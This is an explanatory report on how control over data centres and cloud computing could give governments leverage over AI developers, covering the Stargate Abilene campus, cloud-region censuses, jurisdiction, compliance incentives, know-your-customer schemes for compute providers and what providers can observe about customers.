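# Hosting and Cloud Access Controls as Leverage over AI Systems

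## How AI systems depend on data centres and cloud services

Hosting and cloud access controls are rules that let a company train or run an AI system on certain computers only if it meets set conditions. For example, outside testers might have to examine the system for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it. These controls are possible because the most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city, and because many AI developers rent those chips from others. How much a control can achieve depends on who owns the land, the building, the chips and the model, and on which of these owners could stop the system.

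The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds very large amounts of text, images or other data through a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the computers alter these step by step until the program predicts the data well. The finished weights are the model. Inference is running the model to answer a request or carry out a task, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Large-scale training has tied developers to big single sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, observes that training a large system required chips in the same physical place. Inference is easier to spread, since copies of the weights can sit in many data centres and answer separate requests.

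Developers measure the size of an AI training run by the compute, or computing power, it uses, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with fewer than 10²³ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as AlphaFold 2 and more than any developer had used by then.

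### One model and its layers

GPT-6 Astra, which the American developer OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because much about its suppliers is public. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that it built Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) at a Texas site of Stargate, its data-centre programme. The site is almost certainly the campus at Abilene. The head of Crusoe, the company that built the campus, said in a post that the model came from Abilene, as The Next Web reports in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, lists no other Stargate site in Texas with working chips at the time.

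Lancium, a developer of sites for data centres, owns the land, according to Data Center Dynamics. It would have to enforce its rights as landlord through the lease and the courts, which is slow. The companies that run the electricity grid could act faster by disconnecting the campus. The campus draws mainly on the Texas grid and keeps a 350-megawatt gas plant on site as a backup, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware alone needs 824 megawatts, so losing the grid connection would shut down more than half of that hardware.

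Texas law requires some large electricity consumers to accept such cuts, though for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Under Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, data centres and other large non-critical consumers must reduce their use when the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect customers, Utility Dive reports. Utilities must also install whatever equipment the cuts require, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The duty covers consumers that connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow, another law firm. Abilene's first two buildings were running by then, but its larger substation was still unfinished in January 2026, and it is unclear how much of the campus the rule covers.

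The operator of a data centre building controls its cooling, doors and internal power supply. At Abilene, Crusoe took on the design, development and operation of the first two buildings, according to CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development*, funded by its joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2024). In the winter of 2025–26, bad weather disrupted the liquid-cooling equipment there and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Crusoe could cause such an outage deliberately, but it would presumably break a contract by doing so, because one large cloud company holds a long lease on the whole eight-building campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025),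 a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers.

That tenant is evidently Oracle, which owns the chips but does not operate the building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle rents the chips' computing power to OpenAI, which runs its own software on it. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). OpenAI also trained Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.5, there on Oracle's cloud, as it wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Oracle could shut OpenAI out remotely by closing its accounts or powering down the servers. It is harder to establish what the contract allows. TechRadar puts the deal at $300 billion, but the conditions for suspending service are not public as far as is known. Oracle also has strong reasons not to cut OpenAI off. In November 2025 it had $248 billion of further lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and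 cloud capacity and mostly for terms of fifteen to nineteen years, and it would owe the rent whether or not a customer was using the machines.

As the developer, OpenAI holds the weights and can stop a training run, withhold the finished model or restrict what it will do. It can also use a model inside the company before any outsider has access, which is called internal deployment. Astra's training involved some internal deployment. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant part in supervising the training. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a system for dangerous capabilities, dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards before it goes into use. If the test takes place just before public release, the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

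The public then reached Astra by several routes. At launch, OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations and promised it within days to ChatGPT subscribers, developers using OpenAI's API, and Microsoft and Amazon cloud customers. Microsoft started with a limited-access programme on its Foundry platform. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, made the model generally available on 8 September through Bedrock, its platform for ready-made models (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). AWS advertises its own inference engine for the service, which suggests that Bedrock customers' requests go to Amazon's machines and that a shutdown at Abilene would not interrupt them. AWS can remove the model from the platform or close a single customer's account. For ordinary retirement, *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS's technical page for customers, commits the company to ending service no sooner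 than 8 September 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months.

The deploying business is at the end of the chain. For example, a bank that builds Astra into its customer service can switch off only its own product. If AWS or OpenAI withdraws the model, the bank has to find another.

These companies' power over Astra also changed over time. During training, Crusoe or Oracle could have halted the model's creation by shutting down the campus. Once OpenAI had the finished weights and could copy them elsewhere, a shutdown would have reduced its computing capacity, but it would still have had the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so even its developer can no longer withdraw it, and only the owners of the machines running a copy can stop that copy.

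### Four ways to obtain compute

The chain of companies at Abilene is unusually long. The chain is shortest when a developer has its own data centre. Meta, for instance, both owns and uses its Prometheus site, so no outside cloud company stands between it and its chips or could refuse it service. Heim and colleagues therefore include such firms in their definition of a compute provider, since a company could otherwise escape a provider's duties by classing its own use as internal.

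In an exclusive cloud partnership, the developer relies on one provider for all its computing. Microsoft once had that position with OpenAI and still holds about 27 per cent of the company, as WTOP News reported in March 2026. An exclusive provider could stop all of a developer's work at once, but if it were also a large shareholder, it would damage its own investment. OpenAI has since spread its work across several providers. It names Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as data-centre partners, and Microsoft still supplies cloud services, so no single provider could now cut it off completely. In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus directly from a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI is itself the tenant there, whereas Oracle is the tenant at Abilene.

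In ordinary rental, the usual cloud business, a provider sells computing time to many customers, and either side can turn to someone else when the contract ends. Customers include individuals, government agencies and large technology companies. Epoch AI, for example, lists Microsoft as the user of a CoreWeave site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A very large rental can resemble a partnership in practice, because few other providers could take over the work at short notice.

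In the last arrangement, a customer sends requests over the internet to a model running in another country and receives only the answers, without renting any chips. OpenAI trained Astra in Texas and, according to its summary of training content under the EU's AI Act, placed it on the EU market on 3 September 2026. A user in Europe may not know which country the model runs in, since that depends on the platform and the region it assigns. If the model runs abroad, the user's government has no data centre to inspect or local operator to instruct, though it still has authority over the business that uses the model. Heim and colleagues exclude sellers of ready-made models from their definition of compute providers, so duties on IaaS companies alone would not cover this kind of access.

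### The largest sites

Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they contain specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The table combines the power estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* with its separate list of owners and users. The figures are for IT power, which is the electricity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. All six sites are in the United States.

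| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW (complete) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | partly in operation | 2,263 MW (2028) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
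| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | 1,750 MW (2028) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Hyperion | under construction | 1,632 MW (2028) | Meta | Meta |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the order of the first three is uncertain. The order also depends on the measure, because some chips do more work per watt than others. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Its research overview, *AI data centers*, puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at just 7 per cent of that capacity. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and some of the rest is in places too small to find easily.

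Abilene's hardware has the computing power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at about 2 × 10²¹ low-precision operations per second. At that speed, it would take about fourteen hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of computation that the 2023 executive order treated as exceptional. A real training run achieves only part of the peak speed, so it would more realistically take days. Astra's 100,000 GPUs would fill only about two of the eight buildings, if the others hold as many chips as Epoch AI assumes for the first. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

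### Three meanings of "national infrastructure"

Politicians and companies often describe data centres as national infrastructure. They may mean that a data centre is located in the country, that the country's citizens or companies own it, or that the state owns it or pays for it.

Abilene is American in the first two senses. It is not a state project, although President Trump announced Stargate himself, because private funds and loans arranged by JPMorgan Chase paid for the buildings. Epoch AI lists the British company Nscale as the owner of the site at Sines in Portugal and Microsoft as its user, so the site is Portuguese by location only. Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam is Indonesian by location and American by ownership, so the two governments could each claim some authority over it. Stargate UAE is in the Emirates and belongs to an Emirati company, G42, but its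 intended user is OpenAI. Epoch AI projects its first large block of capacity for December 2026.

Public ownership or funding is rarer among the largest providers. Heim and colleagues' example of publicly owned compute is the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which offers computing time to researchers. A state that owns the machines can set conditions on access, as any other provider can, but a state that only subsidises them has just the conditions it attached to the funding.

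AI developers based outside the United States may also rely on American cloud providers. The French company Mistral presented itself as a national champion, but by March 2024 it had entered a compute partnership with a large American provider.

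## Why control over hosting gives a government leverage

A government that can shut an AI developer out of its computers can demand something for leaving it alone, such as an evaluation of each new model. The argument that this works rests on five claims:

1. Dangerous AI systems need a great deal of compute.
2. Governments can detect that much compute, and someone can keep a developer from using it.
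3. The government has authority over whoever can do so.
4. Losing access would cost the developer more than complying.
5. The government can check that the developer has complied.

The argument that control over hosting gives a government leverage fails if any one of its claims is false. For example, a government may have full authority over a data centre but no leverage over a developer that can rent the same chips across the border at the same price.

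### Large and visible computers

Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by using more compute. According to Heim and colleagues, the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years to 2024. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves steadily as compute increases. A developer can use these laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, but usually has to test the model to find out whether it can also break into computer networks. A very large training run is therefore a good reason to examine a model, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

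Some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2 used about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4, and Heim and colleagues warn that a rule strict enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size could also restrict harmless ones. They think compute controls suit risks that come from a few very compute-intensive models. Even for those risks, the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms and chips improve, so the controls work best on developers at the frontier. These are likely to be a handful of companies as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

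Heim and colleagues argue that nobody can buy or run tens of thousands of advanced chips unnoticed. They also argue that the owner of a physical chip can withhold it from a particular user, which is much harder with data or algorithms. However, it is easier to spot a data centre than to learn what is in it. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a study of where cloud companies keep their AI chips, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies. None could or would say how many GPUs the companies had in each place. Governments can require operators to disclose such information, so how well a state can detect compute depends partly on its laws. Norway, for instance, has made data-centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

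### Which states have the chips on their territory

Authority over territory is the easiest kind to enforce, because a state can send inspectors into a building within its borders. To find out which states could use this authority over AI systems, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of cloud regions in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region their work runs in. The researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of three large American providers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded every region and which of five Nvidia chips it offered.

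They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. The table gives the number of regions with each type. A region that offers several types appears in more than one column.

| | All regions | Regions with GPUs | H100 (2023) | A100 (2020) | V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
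| All other countries | 124 | 52 | 1 | 21 | 45 |

The other two chips, the H800 and A800, which Nvidia introduced to get round US restrictions on exports to China, did not appear anywhere.

Fifteen countries besides the United States and China had the A100 or H100, the chips best suited to training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this group the Compute North. Another thirteen, the Compute South, had only the V100, which is slow for training but good enough for inference. All thirteen except Switzerland are in the Global South. The remaining countries, the Compute Desert, had no AI chips from the six providers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think a government in the Compute North could require an audit of the algorithms and data before training starts, while one in the Compute South could mainly decide which finished systems run locally.

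The census counts regions, not chips, so China's higher total does not mean it had more compute. The interviewees generally thought American regions held more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. The census also excluded Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The distribution of compute has changed since then. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert in 2023 and is now the site of Stargate UAE.

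The same researchers later repeated the census with nine providers, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suited to training, and nine had chips suited only to inference. The totals are not directly comparable with those of 2023 because the later census covered more providers. In South America, only Brazil still hosted AI chips in the public cloud, whereas the first census had also found some in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Those three countries had offered only the V100, so a country may stop hosting AI chips when nobody replaces its old ones.

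A state can belong to the Compute North and still have little power over the very largest training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea, all of which are in the Compute North. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. If Italy excluded a frontier developer from training there, the developer would be barely affected.

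### Authority over the company and over the chips

A state can also claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad, which lawyers call the nationality principle. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far this principle would extend American authority. It used public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11 per cent of investment.

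Richardson and colleagues then combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48 per cent of the 46 per cent that is elsewhere, the US government could claim some authority over about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure is rough because it assumes that computing capacity is proportional to investment, because data on China are scarce, and because 36 per cent of the investment had no known operator. They also stress that a legal claim is not the same as control. The host state may make a competing claim, and the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

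Existing laws of this kind mostly concern data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement obtain warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever it is stored, and China's National Intelligence Law may have similar effects abroad. An order to suspend a customer until it passes an evaluation would need a separate legal basis. Still, many governments already worry about the companies' nationality, and companies now sell products meant to reassure them. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, surveyed the "sovereignty" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It found that they offer more domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

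A host government can partly choose which foreign state gains this kind of authority, because it can refuse to let a company build. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) used the 2023 census to test whether governments do so. The estimated odds that a cloud facility belonged to an American rather than a Chinese provider were about 1.5 times as high where a country's balance of imports leaned one standard deviation more towards the United States. They were a third lower where its history of military conflict leaned towards the United States by the same measure. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, but its large cloud facilities were all American. The paper concludes that host governments avoid depending on a power they are in conflict with. The evidence is suggestive, because the data come from a single moment and the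 effects lose statistical significance when the model allows for other differences between countries.

Export law gives a government authority over the chips themselves. The United States can refuse to let a chip leave the country, or let it go only to certain buyers, even if it has no authority over the building or the cloud company. The controls seem to have worked on the public cloud, since no cloud region in China offered the H100 in 2023. They also affect far more places than American cloud companies do. Richardson and colleagues found at least some American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify. But export law is weaker after delivery, because the exporting state usually needs the help of the operator or the host to influence how a chip installed abroad is used. Buyers may also find substitutes in time, such as the AI chips Huawei is developing.

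At Abilene, the land, the cloud company and the chip designs are all American. In Malaysia in October 2023, they belonged to three different states. The census found one cloud region there, and it offered Nvidia's V100. Malaysia's large-scale cloud facilities were all Chinese-owned at the time, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note in their later article. Suppose that a developer rented those chips and that Malaysia wanted an outside evaluation of its model:

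- Malaysia could inspect the building, cut off its electricity or refuse permission to extend it. It could not make the Chinese company stay.
- China could order the company to close the developer's account or, if its law allowed, to withhold records from Malaysian inspectors. It could not make Malaysia host the data centre.
- The United States could not enter the building or give the company orders. It could stop Nvidia from supplying newer chips, and it would have had to change its rules to stop more V100s, which were exempt from its export controls.

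Any of the three could therefore disrupt the service, but none could guarantee that it kept running. If Malaysia and China gave the company contradictory orders, it would have to break one state's law or leave. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft have since announced or opened cloud regions in Malaysia, which gives the country more choice. A developer that switched to either company would exchange a provider under China's authority for one under US authority.

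### When complying is cheaper than leaving

Authority over a data centre helps only if the developer would rather comply than go elsewhere. A simple condition describes the choice. The developer complies if

c ≤ r + m

where c is the cost of the evaluation and the delay it causes, r is the extra cost of running the system elsewhere, and m is the local business that the developer would lose by leaving.

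In a hypothetical case, the evaluation and delay would cost a developer $20 million, and running elsewhere would cost an extra $5 million. If the developer would lose no local business by leaving, leaving is $15 million cheaper than complying, so it leaves. If it would also lose $50 million of local business, leaving costs $55 million, so it complies. Complying becomes cheaper once the local business at stake exceeds $15 million.

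A rule that covers only hosting may put little of a developer's local business at risk, because the developer can move its computers abroad and keep serving the same customers over the internet. The developer may not be able to do this if those customers need their data to stay in the country or if the government also restricts the sale of the service. If neither is true, the government has to rely on the cost of moving for leverage.

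How easily developers can move AI work to another country depends on the type of work. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers could usually send training to American cloud regions with no significant loss of performance. Inference is harder to move in some cases, because a voice assistant becomes annoying to use if its answers have to cross an ocean, and sending data over long distances costs money. Since training is the easiest work to move, the case for requiring audits before training in the Compute North is weaker. Countries in the Compute South may have more leverage over the inference they host, even though their chips are older.

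Moving is much harder at the frontier, because very few sites could take over a training run the size of Astra's. If the United States refused a developer access to all the large sites on its territory, the developer might have to wait years for an equivalent abroad. The same refusal by Italy would have almost no effect. The United States has this leverage because it has so many of the largest sites, and would lose some of it if other countries built comparable ones.

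A government can also lower c. Suppose the hypothetical $20 million consists of $4 million for testing and $16 million for an eight-week delay, at $2 million a week. If the government finishes testing in four weeks, c falls to $12 million, and the developer will comply with only $7 million of local business at stake instead of $15 million. Faster evaluators therefore give a government more leverage, as long as the tests remain good enough to be useful.

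Host states can raise the cost of leaving further by agreeing to require evaluations. If the alternative country also requires one, at a cost of c′, leaving costs r + m + c′. A developer that faces the same evaluation cost in both countries gains nothing by moving between them, but it could still move to a third country with enough chips and no such rule.

### Terms before and after construction

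The economist Raymond Vernon described how this kind of bargain changes over time in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies. A mining company that has not yet invested can choose between countries, so governments offer it low taxes and light rules. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere, so the government can raise taxes or add conditions, and the company will tolerate a lot before it abandons its investment. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms become obsolete once the company has spent its money. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares states' efforts to control AI with their earlier fight for control over oil, the sort of industry Vernon had in mind.

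A data centre seems to fit his theory well. Nobody can move the building, the substation or the grid connection, and tenants such as Oracle have signed long leases. If a host introduced an evaluation rule after construction, these companies could not leave cheaply.

However, the company with the sunk investment may not be the one the government wants to influence. The landlord and the cloud provider are tied to the site, while the developer may have nothing there except a contract and some data. The developer could move its training to another region once it found available chips. The provider would then have a strong reason to lobby against the rule or look for other customers. A developer that owns its data centre, as Meta does, fits Vernon's theory better.

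The bargain also starts again when the chips need replacing. Nvidia released the three main chips in the census in 2017, 2020 and 2023. A host that imposes harsh terms on a finished data centre may keep the building but lose the next generation of hardware and any later projects the company had planned. Large cloud companies also depend less on any single place than a mine does. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give this as one reason governments struggle to control these companies through conditional operating licences, but add that a host can still block foreign investment before it happens.

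Host governments can also have leverage before construction. Morgan Stanley warns in a research note that "capital alone no longer clears a site" because local opposition in the United States has become a serious risk for developers (Fortune, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment argues that governments able to shorten approval times can use this to shape their deals with data-centre companies. A company racing its competitors might accept an evaluation condition in exchange for getting its permit a year early. A condition agreed at that stage also causes less resentment than one imposed when the company can no longer leave.

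### Seeing through a network and shutting others out

Vernon's theory concerns one company and one host country. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, such as those for payments and internet traffic. These networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because users gain by joining the hub that others already use. Companies built the hubs for efficiency and profit, but the states with authority over the hubs gained a source of power over everyone who depends on them. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

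Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use this position. In the "panopticon effect", it collects the information that passes through a hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it limits or penalises other people's use of the hub. With cloud computing, a government would be using the panopticon effect if it learned from a provider which customers were renting thousands of chips, and the chokepoint effect if it made the provider close an account.

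A state may be able to use a hub only for surveillance or only to exclude others. Farrell and Newman argue that it needs both authority over the hub and suitable laws and institutions at home. EU privacy law, for example, limits how much data internet companies may collect, which makes it harder for European governments to use those companies for surveillance. If the hubs are in several states, those states have to work together to exclude anyone. The United States and China both have large cloud companies, so neither can cut a developer off from cloud services worldwide by itself.

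Compute may not work like a payment network. A bank needs the network that other banks use, whereas a developer can train a model on any sufficiently large cluster, regardless of who else uses it. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Ordinary cloud computing is close to that exception because several providers offer the same chips. Frontier training is further from it because few sites are large enough, but this scarcity comes from the cost of building them and could ease as more companies build.

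The threat of shutting a developer out is useful only if the government can tell whether the developer is complying. Chips and electricity are fairly easy to count, which is why Heim and colleagues list quantifiability among the advantages of compute. An evaluation is harder to check, because the government has to know that the developer submitted the right model, that the tests were honest, and that the system now running is the one the testers examined. Records of chip use may reveal an undeclared training run, but they cannot show any of these things.

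A developer can therefore also stay and cheat. Let q be the probability that the government discovers the cheating and excludes the developer. If exclusion is the only penalty, cheating costs q × (r + m) on average. In the invented case with $50 million of local business, honest compliance costs $20 million and exclusion costs $55 million, so cheating is cheaper unless q is above about 36 per cent. A government with weak inspectors would need a larger threat, such as a heavy fine, to make compliance cheaper than cheating.

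### Whether hosting also brings a duty

International law may oblige a host state to use some of this power. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. The court said a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

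*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on international law, applies states' duty of due diligence to compute. It deals with "grey-zone" operations, such as AI-supported influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance, which can harm a state without clearly breaking the rules on force or intervention. Liability after the event often comes too late for such harm. Cloud companies can identify their customers, keep records and restrict access, so a state could carry out its duty by regulating them. The companies themselves would have no such general duty under international law. How much the state should require of them would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, and on the state's knowledge, control over the infrastructure and available means.

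The argument applies only where a due-diligence duty already exists, and states disagree about whether they have one for cyber operations. It also supports some measures better than others. The paper proposes customer identification, record keeping, reports of specified high-risk activity and targeted suspensions. A host that knew a customer was attacking hospitals abroad and did nothing would struggle to justify its inaction. The case for requiring a host to have every frontier model evaluated before release is much weaker, because nobody knows at that point whether a given model will cause harm.

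A state other than the host can also control infrastructure. If China can order a Chinese provider in Malaysia to close an account, the same reasoning might give China a duty as well. A state that monitors large customers also learns of more dangers, so it may have to act on more of them than a state that does not. The *Corfu Channel* judgment limits the advantage of not monitoring, since the court inferred from the circumstances that Albania knew about the mines, without requiring proof that anyone had told its government.

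## What cloud providers can know about their customers, and what they can do

A government that relies on cloud providers to help supervise AI developers is limited by what the providers know and can do. Providers know how much computing power each customer rents, because they charge for it, but they know far less about how the customer uses it. They normally promise not to look at customers' code and data.

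In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers in the regulation of frontier AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Governments already give private companies such roles in other industries. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

### The four roles

A provider acts as a securer when it protects a developer's model from theft. It guards the building, updates the machines' firmware, keeps customers' work separate and runs firewalls. Heim and colleagues think that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic hackers, but almost certainly not a well-resourced group working for a state. The customer is still responsible for its own staff and passwords. If a hacker steals the login of an employee who is allowed to download the model's weights, the provider's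 guards and firewalls will probably not help.

Cloud providers keep records of who their customers are and how much computing power they use. If an AI system caused a large financial loss, investigators could use these records to find out which company had trained it. The records would be much less useful if the customer had given false details or rented the chips through a shell company.

As a verifier, a provider also checks what customers say. Suppose a developer claims it used a cluster to train several small models, none large enough to report. If the network data show all the machines working together on one job for weeks, the provider has reason to question the claim. But if the developer claims it ran a required safety test on the model, the provider cannot confirm this without seeing the code or data.

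A provider acting as an enforcer restricts a customer's access, for example by refusing a large order until the developer proves that it has notified the government, taking away some of the chips during an investigation, or closing the account. Providers can do this today because they control the hardware. However, they can act against an account much more easily than against a model. If a regulator banned a model, a provider that cannot look inside its customers' work would not know which customers were running it.

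### Know-your-customer checks

Records and sanctions are of little use if the provider does not know who the customer is. Banks have long had to establish this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Their scheme, which they designed for the United States, has six steps:

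1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.
2. The provider works out which customers will cross the threshold. It often knows in advance, because customers usually have to negotiate such large orders with its sales staff. Otherwise it counts the hours for which a customer uses each chip, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
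3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, who are the people who own at least a quarter of it or exercise substantial control over it. The provider checks these details against government registers and asks in general terms what the compute is for.
4. The provider compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles that the government has defined, and reports any match. Warning signs might include a place on a US sanctions list, an unclear source of money, or an order much larger than current leading models require.
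5. During the rental, the provider looks for changes. For example, a customer that said it would run a finished model might start using the chips in a way that resembles training.
6. The provider cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks, and keeps records of whom it accepted and refused. The government can order it to suspend other customers and can fine it for breaking the rules.

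One objection to the threshold is that a customer's identity matters more than the amount of compute they use. The blog Interconnected made this argument in 2023, when the White House was preparing its executive order on AI. Its example is a terrorist group running a tiny job on an American company's chips abroad, which a US regulator would presumably want to know about. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss such cases, but think that monitoring everyone would produce too much information to be useful. They also suggest a compromise: light identity checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold.

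The US government took up part of the idea. The executive order of October 2023 called for customer checks, and the Commerce Department proposed rules in early 2024, but only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues then argued for including domestic developers. They also extended the 2023 proposal to cover large-scale inference, which Egan and Heim had left out, and readings such as power use and network traffic. Neither paper tested whether a provider could recognise training from these readings, but other researchers did in 2026.

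### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers often already collect detailed technical readings to maintain their machines and improve their services. The table summarises what a provider can learn and how a customer could mislead it.

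| Information | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who holds the account | False details or a front company |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Whether machines are working on one job, and perhaps what kind | Changing how the work runs, which makes it less efficient |
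| Activity of each chip and its memory | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps on what | Changing how the work runs, which makes it less efficient |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is actually doing | Providers do not normally collect this |

A provider that respects its customers' privacy cannot see what a model is for, what data it learns from or what it will be able to do. If a company trained one model on novels and another on virus genomes, using the same chips for the same number of days, the provider's bills for the two would be identical.

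What a provider can measure also depends on the type of rental. On many machines, the provider runs software underneath the customer's and can use it to take readings. A customer who rents a "bare metal" machine controls all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and can measure the machine's electricity use, but may not be able to read the activity of individual chips.

Confidential computing hides even more from the provider, but it could also let customers prove things that the provider cannot see. The chip runs the customer's code and holds its data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can then issue a signed statement about what it ran. A developer could use this statement to prove, without revealing its model, that it had carried out a particular evaluation. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated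 such proofs in commercial use.

### Estimating the compute

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used by multiplying four numbers:

C = N × p × u × t

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation and t is the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which depends partly on how long they wait for data from each other.

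Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP after about 289 days.

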